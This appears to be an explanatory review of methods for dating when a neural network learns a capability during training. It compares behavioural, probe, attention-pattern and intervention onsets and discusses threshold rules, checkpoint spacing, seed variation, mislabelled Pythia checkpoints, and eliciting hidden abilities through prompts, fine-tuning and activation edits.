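# When a model learns something: comparing the dates given by behaviour, probes, attention patterns and interventions during training

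## What it means to date a capability

A neural network acquires its abilities gradually, over thousands or millions of small adjustments to its internal numbers. Researchers often want to know when a particular ability appeared. They can test the network's answers, look inside it for the relevant information, look for internal structure that could produce those answers, or interfere with that structure and see whether the answers change. These methods often give different dates for the same training run.

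In a single-author preprint, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a model of 30 million parameters on questions about an invented world. Each question names a starting entity and a chain of relations, and the right answer is the entity at the end of the chain, one of forty. He then took questions that the model still got wrong and trained a simple classifier to identify the correct entity from the model's internal state just before the answer. In one version of the task, the classifier was right about 10 per cent of the time, against under 5 per cent on an untrained copy of the model. Judged by its output, the model has not yet learned the answers to these questions, although the classifier result suggests that a faint trace of them is already present. Neither measurement settles whether the model uses that trace.

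### Inside a training run

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts in steps. At each step, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text. The loss measures how badly it did, as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. In the Pythia models, which much of the research uses, one step covers about 2.1 million tokens and a full run has 143,000 steps.

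A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one training step. Researchers can load it later and test the network as it was at that step. They usually report held-out accuracy, the share of right answers on items absent from the training data, because a network can do well on its training items by memorising them.

The weights stay fixed while a checkpoint runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for one input. A transformer keeps a long vector of them for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers commonly call this running sum the residual stream, as Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) do in *Birth of a Transformer*. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, an early layer's output tends to stay available to later layers and to researchers who inspect the stream.

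Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For the token at position t, a head gives each position s up to and including t a weight proportional to exp((W_K x_s)·(W_Q x_t)), where x_s and x_t are the two tokens' vectors and W_K and W_Q are learned matrices. These weights, which sum to one, are the head's attention pattern. The head then adds to position t a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to their weights.

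Some patterns are distinctive enough to identify a mechanism. If a sequence contains *a* followed by *b*, and *a* then appears again, an induction head helps the network predict *b*. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The head in the lower layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so the position of *b* records that *a* came before it. The induction head, in the higher layer, attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies *b* from there to the output.

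### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind takes an activation vector *a* and computes σ(w·a + b), where σ converts the result into a probability. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model. A probe can do well just because some answers are more common than others, or because even an untrained network's activations contain a good deal of information about its input. Lam-Muir therefore compared his probe with uniform guessing, with a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer, and with an untrained network. From here on, a property is *readable* when a probe for it beats controls of this kind, though the network may not use that property. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what activations contain. In *Understanding AI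 from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

To test for use, researchers change the activations of a checkpoint while it runs.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the experimenters cut the first layer's direct contribution to the output, holding the second layer's activations at their normal values, to check that the second layer's heads were the ones doing the task.
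- Patching replaces an activation with one from another run or another position. The experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped internal states during a model's written reasoning, which often changed the candidate answer that the model was about to mention but changed its eventual answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases, against 0.3 per cent with no swap.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, another single-author preprint, pushed activations along the direction that a probe used to read the right answer, and measured whether the right answer's score rose relative to its best rival.

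### Four onsets

An onset is the first training step at which a stated measure meets a stated criterion. Four of them recur throughout the research.

| Onset | Question it answers | Typical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Does the model do it? | Held-out accuracy passes a fixed threshold |
| Probe | Is the information there? | A probe beats its controls |
| Pattern | Is the structure there? | A head's attention weights concentrate on the right tokens |
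| Causal | Does the output depend on it? | An ablation, patch or steering edit changes the answer more than a matched control edit does |

Each date is as arbitrary as the criterion used to set it. Lam-Muir required held-out accuracy above 95 per cent for behavioural onset. When he closed the study, one version of his model had reached 91.3 per cent on chains of five relations, so that ability has no onset date, though it would have had one with a threshold of 90 per cent. Dates based on attention patterns also depend on a threshold. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* measures the pattern on the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" as the attention from the final A to the 0 (the correct label) minus the attention from the final A to the 1. Researchers still have to decide how large this difference must be before the head counts as formed.

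Another weakness of causal onsets is that a null result may come from a faulty intervention method. One steering method in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* changed none of 400 answers in a check designed to confirm that it worked, and the researchers rightly declined to interpret its other results. A late causal onset can therefore mean either that the network came to depend on something late or that the researchers used the wrong edit.

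The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely a capability can be dated. Xun examined eight checkpoints per model, the earliest at step 1,000, and found the target information almost perfectly readable at that first checkpoint in every size of model. The probe onset is therefore at or before step 1,000, but it can't be dated more precisely. The set also has no untrained network, so it can't show how much of the readability came from training.

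### Training time and inference time

"Early" can refer to training time, measured across checkpoints, or to inference time, measured across a network's layers as it processes one input. The two are especially easy to confuse in Lam-Muir's model, which applies the same block of four layers repeatedly as it processes an input, so "early" could mean after few repetitions of the block or after few updates to the weights.

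The title *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) can mislead because "early" and "late" refer to layers, not stages of training. The paper studies a model that infers how expert its conversational partner is. The inferred expertise is most readable at layer 8, but editing it there has no effect on the output; edits begin to work near layer 36. Training might have built the machinery around layer 36 long before or long after the representation at layer 8, and the experiment doesn't show which.

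Bietti and colleagues found a case in which a network learned its components in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. They generated sequences in which certain trigger characters were always followed by a particular output character, with the pairing redrawn for every sequence, so that a network could predict the output only from earlier parts of the sequence. A two-layer transformer solves this with an induction head. When the trained network runs, the second layer depends on the first layer's result. During training, the network learned the second layer's output matrix first, then the second layer's attention, and finally the first layer's attention.

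At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the output matrix receives a mixture of everything in the context. The correct character is always in that mixture and the others may not be, which gives the matrix enough signal to learn what each character should predict. Focusing attention becomes useful only after that. When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 iterations, the attention matrices learned nothing in that time. The order between the two layers' attention was less strict. It was easier to learn the second layer's attention before the first's than the reverse, and training them together seemed to help both. The model was heavily simplified, with its embeddings and several matrices fixed at random values. The experiment proves that a model can learn its parts in the reverse of the order in which it uses them, but it doesn't show how often this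 happens in ordinary language models.

### Competence, performance and the word "learned"

Linguists have long distinguished between competence and performance, and the distinction applies to something like the opening case. In Chomsky's 1965 formulation, as set out in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is the constrained way that knowledge shows up in actual speech. Cognitive scientists extended the distinction to capacities in general. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the two standard illustrations. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. According to the same paper, people who study language models mostly consider the first possibility and overlook the second.

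*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A false-belief test measures, roughly, whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model not trained to follow instructions may fail the test because it cannot answer in the required format, even while assigning higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. A flat behavioural score therefore does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

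Competence is harder to locate, and researchers have looked for it in different places. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates it in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text, and treats prompted answers as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) locates it in internal activations. Models scored higher on that measure than when prompted, and instruction tuning (further training on following requests) improved performance while hardly changing competence. Teaching notes from the Bau Lab reserve the word "learn" for the loss on task-specific data. Applied to a single training run, these three measures could give three different steps at which the model learned something, each defensible. *Language Models as Models of Language* treats as unsettled whether language models can serve as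 models of linguistic competence at all, because the answer depends on contested theoretical assumptions.

Equating competence with what a probe can read is the riskiest of these choices. We can reasonably credit the student who panics with knowing the answer because she would give it on a calmer day. But a probe may find a trace of the answer that the rest of the network never uses, so there is no guarantee that the network would give the answer under other conditions. For Lam-Muir's model, it is safer to avoid the word "learned" and report that the model had not reached the behavioural criterion on those questions, that a probe beat its controls, and that he ran no intervention to test whether the output depended on what the probe found.

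### Which models allow it

Dating anything inside a network requires several checkpoints from training, and a finished model is only one checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that models are snapshots of a process in time, and that explaining why a behaviour developed requires studying that process.

The standard resource is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on a large text collection and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, with the data in the same order throughout. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Earlier public suites had far fewer. The BLOOM model with the fewest checkpoints had 8, and the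 OPT model with the fewest had 2. Even in Pythia, a change that begins and ends between steps 20,000 and 21,000 will look like a jump, and researchers often use only some of the checkpoints to save computation. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of the 154, with gaps of 10,000 steps after step 3,000.

A single run also has only one set of random starting weights and one random data order, so a lag between two onsets in that run could be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten at each of five model sizes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) had earlier provided 25 runs of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs.

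Larger and more recent models have since joined these. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with thousands of intermediate checkpoints for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion version because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion with enough checkpoints. The successor to OLMo 2, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), also has checkpoints from the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. The LLM360 project released two 7-billion-parameter models in *LLM360* (2023), with checkpoints, the optimiser's internal state and the exact data sequence, and a fully open 65-billion-parameter model in *LLM360 K2* (2025). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with checkpoints from every major stage of training.

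Public model files need checking. Xun compared the contents of each download and found copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with different step labels but identical weights. Anyone who used them without knowing this would have measured the same network twice and recorded no change between those steps.

Developers of most well-known models release much less. For open-weight models such as Qwen 3, they publish the final weights, which allow probes and interventions on the finished network but don't show when it learned something. Ettinger and colleagues note that for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, even the base model from before instruction training is unavailable. With a closed model that accepts only prompts, an outsider can study only behaviour, and cannot get even the string probabilities that *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large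 language models* treats as the natural place to look for competence. Successive public versions of a closed model are a poor substitute for checkpoints, because an outsider cannot tell whether two versions came from the same training run.

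## Dating a capability from what the model outputs

Researchers usually compare the other dates against behavioural onset. To find it, they give every checkpoint the same test, plot the scores against training steps, and use a rule to choose one step on the curve. Different rules can give very different dates for the same curve.

### Threshold rules

The simplest rule dates a capability to the first checkpoint whose score passes a fixed threshold. The rule does not account for later scores, which can fall back below the threshold. Xun measured how closely the Pythia models' own output scores tracked the right answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.647 at step 1,000 and 0.475 at step 2,000. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule dates the ability to step 1,000, even though the model scored below 0.6 at the next four checkpoints and did not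 pass it again until step 32,000.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, defines behavioural onset as the first step at which accuracy reaches 50 per cent and stays there for at least three checkpoints in a row. He trained six transformers, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight algorithmic tasks such as sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. His definition gave dates for 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model, ranging from step 100 for comparing two numbers to step 56,000 for multiplying two-digit numbers. The same three-checkpoint rule would move the onset in Xun's example from step 1,000 to step 32,000.

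Both undated cases involve two-digit multiplication. The smallest model completed its training without reaching 50 per cent, but Billa ran short of computing power and stopped training the largest at step 18,000. The models that did learn the task needed between 43,000 and 56,000 steps, so the largest might well have learned it with more training.

A 50 per cent threshold is also much harder to reach on some tasks than on others. A model that guesses has almost no chance of reaching it on multiplication. The parity task, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones, has only two possible answers, so a model that has learned only to give one of them will score about 50 per cent. If its score at each checkpoint were independent and equally likely to fall just above or just below the threshold, it would need 14 checkpoints, on average, to get three passes in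 a row. That is 1,400 steps at the 100-step intervals Billa used early in training. His onsets for six-bit parity run from step 600 to step 3,700, and some of them may mark when a model learned the format of the answer. A threshold of 75 per cent, halfway between chance and a perfect score, would make that less likely. Billa reports that his results are robust to the choice of threshold, but individual dates would still change.

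The number of test items also matters. Billa used 1,000 for each of these tests, so a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent will usually score within about 3 points of that. His logical-deduction test for the Pythia models has 26 items, which widens the margin to about 19 points.

The "three in a row" requirement covers more training steps when checkpoints are further apart. Three of Billa's early checkpoints span 200 steps, and three of Pythia's regular ones span 2,000. The last three that Xun used run from step 32,000 to step 143,000. An ability that first appears at either of the last two checkpoints cannot qualify, however well the model performs.

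Lam-Muir's mastery rule, which requires accuracy above 95 per cent, protects much better against guessing and partial strategies that work on the easier questions. But it makes the date depend on the end of the learning curve, which is often the slowest part. A few ambiguous or mislabelled test questions can also keep the score below 95 per cent permanently, so that a capability the model has reliably learned never gets a date.

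### The break-point formula

Another approach is to look for a bend in the curve and not set a level at all. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from three random starting points and tested its grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable English and the other is not. The model is right when it scores the acceptable sentence as more likely. Guessing therefore earns 50 per cent, and a 50 per cent threshold would be useless. For a score f at training step t, and a distance Δ that the researcher chooses, they defined the break as

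break(f, Δ) = argmax over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The formula finds the step where the first exceeds the second by the most, which is roughly where improvement accelerates most.

For example, a score might stay at 0 until step 10,000, rise in a straight line to 1 at step 14,000, and stay there. With Δ = 1,000, the break is at step 10,000, where the climb starts. A 50 per cent threshold gives step 12,000 and a 95 per cent threshold gives step 13,800. The steps around the break are the place to look for what set off the change, while the 95 per cent date is a better guide to when the ability became dependable.

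Dating two measures by different rules can produce a false gap between them. If a probe's score and the behavioural score both followed this curve exactly, a researcher who dated the probe by a 95 per cent threshold and the behaviour by its break would report that the behaviour came 3,800 steps before the probe.

The break can date abilities that never reach a high score, such as the one whose curve ends at 91.3 per cent, which Lam-Muir's threshold left undated. But the formula returns a step even when the curve has no real bend, and noise then determines which one. It also returns only one step, so it misses the smaller of two separate climbs. The result can depend heavily on the choice of Δ. With Δ = 5,000 in the example above, every step from 9,000 to 10,000 ties for the maximum, so the break could fall up to 1,000 steps before the score began to move. For a quantity that falls as the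 model improves, such as the loss, the researcher has to reverse the sign, or the formula finds the end of the drop.

### How the metric moves the date

Even with the rule fixed, the date depends on what counts as a right answer. Suppose a model must produce answers five tokens long, and its per-token accuracy p, the share of individual tokens it gets right, rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. Per-token accuracy passes 50 per cent at step 5,000. Another metric, exact match, counts an answer as right only if all five tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the exact-match score is p^5, which is only about 3 per cent at step 5,000. It passes 50 per cent near step 8,706, when p reaches the fifth root of 0.5, about 0.871.

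| Rule | Onset by per-token accuracy | Onset by exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 50 per cent | 5,000 | 8,706 |
| Passes 95 per cent | 9,500 | 9,898 |
| Break, with Δ = 1,000 | None: the line has no upward bend | 9,000 |

Changing the metric moves the 50 per cent date by about 3,700 steps but the 95 per cent date by only about 400. The break for exact match is an artefact of the formula. Because p^5 rises faster and faster until the score reaches its ceiling, the break always falls Δ steps before the end, so Δ = 500 would put it at step 9,500.

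Longer answers push the date even later. With ten tokens, exact match passes 50 per cent near step 9,330. If errors are correlated, so that a model tends to get all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact match stays close to per-token accuracy and its onset moves earlier, towards step 5,000. Errors in real answers are seldom independent, so the size of the shift has to be measured on the model's own outputs.

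Exact match also makes learning look faster. In this example, per-token accuracy takes 8,000 steps to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, while exact match takes about 3,500.

### Is sudden emergence an artefact?

The contrast between those two curves is central to a long-running dispute. Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent from smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for getting closer to the right answer, so steady improvement in the underlying probabilities can look like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. If so, a continuous metric applied to the same models should show gradual progress. The dispute began with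 models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to successive checkpoints of one model.

Billa found this divergence on all his tasks, with log-probability crossing its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 per cent. He still dated his onsets by accuracy, because when log-probability crossed its midpoint the models typically answered between 0 and 15 per cent of questions correctly.

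That seems the right decision. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about the shape of the curve and doesn't make the later date wrong. At step 5,000, the imaginary model above gets the complete answer right about 3 per cent of the time, so anyone who needs complete answers can fairly say it can't yet do the task. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the exact-match curve that something sudden happened inside the network around step 8,700.

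Some jumps, however, remain when the metric changes. Chen and colleagues saw BERT's loss fall steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all their runs. Loss reflects every small gain, so a pass mark could not have created that drop. The break in the BLiMP score came late in the drop, after a spike in attention between grammatically related words. Chen and colleagues report that the breaks remain when they use continuous metrics or plot the curves against the overall size of the network's weights instead of the number of steps.

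Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in Pythia. They gave the models a single prompt, such as a repeated sequence of numbers to continue, and tracked the probability of the correct next token. This probability stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Probability is a weaker test than loss, though, because it can exaggerate a change even though it is continuous. A network computes a score for every token and turns those scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If the log-odds of the correct token rise at a steady rate from −5 to +5, its probability follows an S-shaped curve from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes only 44 per cent of that time. With checkpoints far enough apart, even this steady change could look like a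 jump. Plotting the log-odds would show whether the underlying change was steady.

The same researchers have better evidence from an artificial task. They trained a one-layer transformer to output 16 bits, each of which depended on three input bits. Here the loss itself stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply. They plotted the loss on each output bit separately and found that the drops came from the network learning the rule for one bit at a time.

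A leap in exact match is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but a metric can also hide sudden changes. If a test averages over many items and the model learns each one abruptly but at a different step, the average will rise smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia on single prompts because the ability to do a task emerged at slightly different times on different prompts. A smooth average on a large benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model learned the individual items gradually.

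### What checkpoint spacing does to dates and lags

Gaps between checkpoints make any single date uncertain, and the lag between two dates even more uncertain. Suppose there are checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and a probe first passes its threshold at step 4,000 and behaviour at step 8,000. The probe could have passed at any step after 2,000, and behaviour at any step after 4,000. The lag between the two checkpoints is 4,000 steps, but the true lag could be anywhere from almost zero, if the probe passed at step 4,000 and behaviour immediately afterwards, to nearly 6,000 steps, if the probe passed just after step 2,000 and behaviour at step 8,000.

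When one onset lies between steps a and b and the other between steps c and d, the lag from the first to the second lies between c − b and d − a. This assumes that each measure crosses its threshold once and stays above it. If both measures first pass their thresholds at step 8,000 in the example, either onset could have preceded the other by up to 4,000 steps.

When the gap between checkpoints doubles each time, onset dates are least precise late in training. On Xun's scale, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.815 at step 64,000 and 0.909 at step 143,000, the next checkpoint he used. An onset defined as passing 0.9 could fall anywhere in those 79,000 steps, more than half of the run.

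Baherwani and colleagues place each onset at the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the midpoint is off by at most 500 steps. They find the right pair by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle, discarding the half of the run that cannot contain the onset, and repeating. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they say they verified for their tasks. Researchers need to check this because a score can be high early and then dip for a long time, as it did for the 1-billion-parameter model in Xun's study.

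Retraining a model and saving it more often gives finer dates. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is a version of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. It has about a hundred checkpoints over those 10,000 steps, compared with 21 for the original. From step 2,000 onwards, its loss on held-out text stays within 0.056 of the original's, but at step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287. Dates from the first thousand or so steps of the new run are therefore precise but may not apply to the original.

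### How far onsets vary between runs

Even a precise onset date applies to only one run. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had different random seeds, the numbers from which the training software generates its random choices. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million had learned to continue the repeated sequence by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. The successful runs learned it at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

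Zhao and colleagues' work on the random scaling of emergent capabilities (2025) had reported a related pattern in finished models. As Baherwani and colleagues describe it, models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it, depending on the seed, and the share that succeed rises with size. An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. A mean score of 50 per cent across ten runs might come from five that solve the task and five that don't, and an onset read from the averaged curve would not match the date of any actual run. Averaging the dates of only the successful runs is also misleading, because it leaves out every run that would have needed more time.

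The timing looks far steadier in BERT, where Chen and colleagues found the steep fall in loss in the same part of training in all three of their runs. One likely reason for the contrast is that BLiMP scores and loss are averaged over many sentences, which smooths out the luck involved in learning any one thing, while a result from a single prompt is not averaged. With only three runs, the study could also have missed an unusual one. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* had sudden spikes in loss during training, according to an unsigned guide to the Pythia releases, although most runs in that study followed broadly similar paths.

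In most of these runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has released versions of the 160-million-parameter model in which the seed changes only one of them. Researchers can use these to find out whether a late onset came from the starting weights or the data order.

An internal event might come before the behaviour in every run, even if both happen much earlier in some runs than in others, so it makes sense to calculate the lag within each run before comparing runs. Agreement on the order is stronger evidence when there are more runs. If the order in each run were a coin toss, three runs would all show the predicted order one time in eight, and ten runs would do so one time in 1,024.

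### Checkpoints with the wrong contents

All of this assumes that the files are correctly labelled. The repeated weights that Xun found in copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model were part of a larger problem. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five generations of this model on Hugging Face, which hosts the files. In the three most recent generations, the copies trained on the standard version of the data were corrupt, while the two oldest generations had no noticeable problems.

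The faults differed by generation. In the third generation, every checkpoint is a copy of the final checkpoint of an older release. In the fourth, all the checkpoints are the same, and they are nearly identical to the final weights of the sister model trained on deduplicated data. In the fifth, which users would normally download, the fault depends on the file format. Two formats have the same fault as the fourth generation. In the remaining format, the weights change from step to step, but they are the sister model's weights.

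Anyone testing the repeated files would find a finished model's abilities already present at the first checkpoint, before any training. Xun detected the repeats by computing a hash of each checkpoint's weights, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Files with the same weights give the same hash, so he required all the hashes within a model's run to differ before he would use it. Checking file sizes or whether the files loaded would not have revealed the fault, because the sizes look normal and the files load without errors. Comparing hashes within one run cannot detect the fifth generation's other fault, because the sister model's weights differ from step to step. Researchers also have to compare hashes between models to catch it. Testing the step 0 checkpoint is an easy extra precaution against repeated files, because an untrained network should do no better than chance.

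Li reported in February 2026 that EleutherAI was repairing the files. EleutherAI has also acknowledged a separate mistake in a smaller model, *Pythia-14M*. According to a notice on the model's page, until 27 February 2026 that address held a model trained on the deduplicated data instead of the standard data. The unsigned guide found that the original run in the published *PolyPythias* evaluations used the deduplicated data at both 14 million and 31 million parameters, while the other nine runs at each size used the standard data. Some of the difference between that run and the rest may therefore come from the data rather than the random seed.

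Li suspects a similar mix-up in the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose checkpoints are otherwise sound. He restarted its training from step 0 on each version of the data, and the standard version consistently produced weights closer to the published ones. In a control with the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as expected if that model is labelled correctly. He calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If he is right, the dates within the 2.8-billion-parameter run remain valid, but comparisons with other sizes would mix the effect of size with the effect of the data.

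Even when checkpoint files are intact, their step labels may not match the number of weight updates. According to EleutherAI's documentation, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the original releases of three Pythia sizes used batches twice as large as the others. EleutherAI relabelled these models' checkpoints to match the rest of the suite by the amount of text seen, so the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from step 500. A lag of 4,000 labelled steps in these models is therefore 2,000 weight updates, though it covers the same number of tokens as in the other models.

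## Better prompts, fine-tuning and edited activations as tests of hidden ability

A behavioural onset depends on how researchers ask the question and how they score the answer. A model may fail one item because the wording is ambiguous, the scoring software cannot parse its answer, or a randomly sampled answer happened to be wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Using many items averages out such accidents, but it doesn't correct for a standard prompt that consistently suits the model badly.

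Elicitation covers the other ways researchers can get a model to show an ability. They can reword the prompt, sample more answers, fine-tune the model (train it briefly on examples of the task) or edit its activations. When they apply one of these methods to every checkpoint, they get a separate behavioural onset, often earlier than the one from the standard test. Between the two dates, the model can be made to do the task even though its score on the standard test is still flat.

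Giving a model more help doesn't always produce better evidence, though. A model with a 1 per cent chance of answering a question correctly will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63 per cent of the time, which may be worth knowing. But guessing on a question with four options will produce at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by setting two thresholds on the probability of a correct answer. Success is practically impossible below the first, which is close to zero, and reliable above the second. A model that only occasionally gets lucky falls between them and isn't counted as having the capability.

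### An image model that could draw small blue circles before it did so on request

The clearest gap between a standard and an elicited onset comes from a small image generator. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise from a random image. Each picture was 32 pixels square and showed one large or small circle in red or blue. The model trained on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. It never saw a small blue circle, so asking for one tested whether it could vary colour and size independently. The results were judged by a separate classifier that had made no errors on held-out images.

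A request to this model is a list of numbers for colour and size. A small embedding network turns them into a vector h, which guides the rest of the model as it generates the image. At checkpoints throughout training, the researchers asked for a small blue circle in three ways:

- The ordinary prompt used the same kind of numbers as in training, where blue was a muted shade with red, green and blue values around (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
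- "Overprompting" exaggerated the colour, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The researchers tried five strengths and kept the best result.
- The activation edit replaced h with h + α·h_blue − β·h_large, where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along directions for strong blue and for large size. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 4 and of β from 0.1 to 1.

None of these methods changes the model's weights. In all five independent runs, edited activations and exaggerated prompts worked from about step 6,000. In some runs, ordinary prompts reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy around 2,000 steps later, at about step 8,000. In the others, ordinary prompts failed, so those runs have a date for when the ability could be elicited but none for when it appeared under ordinary prompts.

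Keeping the best of five prompts gives overprompting an advantage, especially as the weakest of the five was the ordinary prompt. But that can't explain the result, because the same five prompts failed before about step 6,000. If exaggerating the colour could produce a small blue circle regardless of what the model had learned, it should also have worked on those earlier checkpoints, which act as a control.

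Park and colleagues also found a change in the model's ordinary outputs. They plotted each checkpoint as a point in what they call concept space, with accuracy on colour along one axis and accuracy on size along the other. When size was the more conspicuous difference in the training images, a request for a small blue circle at first produced an image closer to a small red circle. As training continued, the path traced by the checkpoints turned sharply towards the corner where both colour and size are right. The turn came at about the same step as the edits and exaggerated prompts began to work, although neither the loss curve nor the accuracy curve changed noticeably at that point. Increasing the contrast between the two colours, or between the two sizes, made the model learn that distinction sooner.

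The researchers interpret this as two phases of learning, in which the model first learns to control colour and size separately and then learns to connect ordinary prompts to that control. To test the second part, they inserted the embedding network from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same step as the other methods, but in others they didn't. The lag is better supported than this explanation of it.

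### How far the image results extend

The pattern partly held up on photographs. Park and colleagues trained the same kind of model on celebrity portraits, leaving out women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, the model still did not produce women in hats when prompted, but edits could make it do so, and the accuracy of those edits rose around step 500,000. In another version, they left out smiling women. The path in concept space turned as before, but the model had not fully learned to combine the two by the end of training.

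In a third experiment, the researchers hid the colour in half the training prompts for red triangles and then asked the model for blue triangles, which it had never seen. Exaggerated prompts reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

They hypothesise from these results that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, and that ordinary prompts may not bring them out. They acknowledge that most of their data is synthetic and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. They also showed that exaggerated prompts help Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with unusual combinations, but this test used a finished model, so it can't show when the ability appeared. None of these experiments dates a hidden ability in a language model.

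### Language tasks with flat scores

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from fine-tuning. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They tested each checkpoint with a few-shot prompt, which showed the model four solved examples before the question. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints, either on 6,000 examples of a single task or on a general collection of instructions, and tested them again.

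On three datasets, few-shot scores stayed flat throughout pretraining: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), XSum (writing one-sentence news summaries) and BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about a passage). Changing the number of solved examples in the prompt made no difference. Yet fine-tuning raised scores on such tasks, and on MNLI the gain was larger at later checkpoints.

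An unfamiliar answer format explains only part of the failure. When the final checkpoint had to write out its MNLI answer, it scored zero. When the researchers compared the scores it gave to the three permitted labels, it chose correctly 32.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A fine-tuned copy reached 79 per cent.

The average gains from fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

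| Checkpoint | Tasks not learned in pretraining | Tasks learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Step 18,000 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Step 342,000 | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| Step 424,000 | 0.297 | 0.010 |
| Step 505,000 | 0.304 | 0.030 |
| Step 592,000 | 0.297 | 0.027 |
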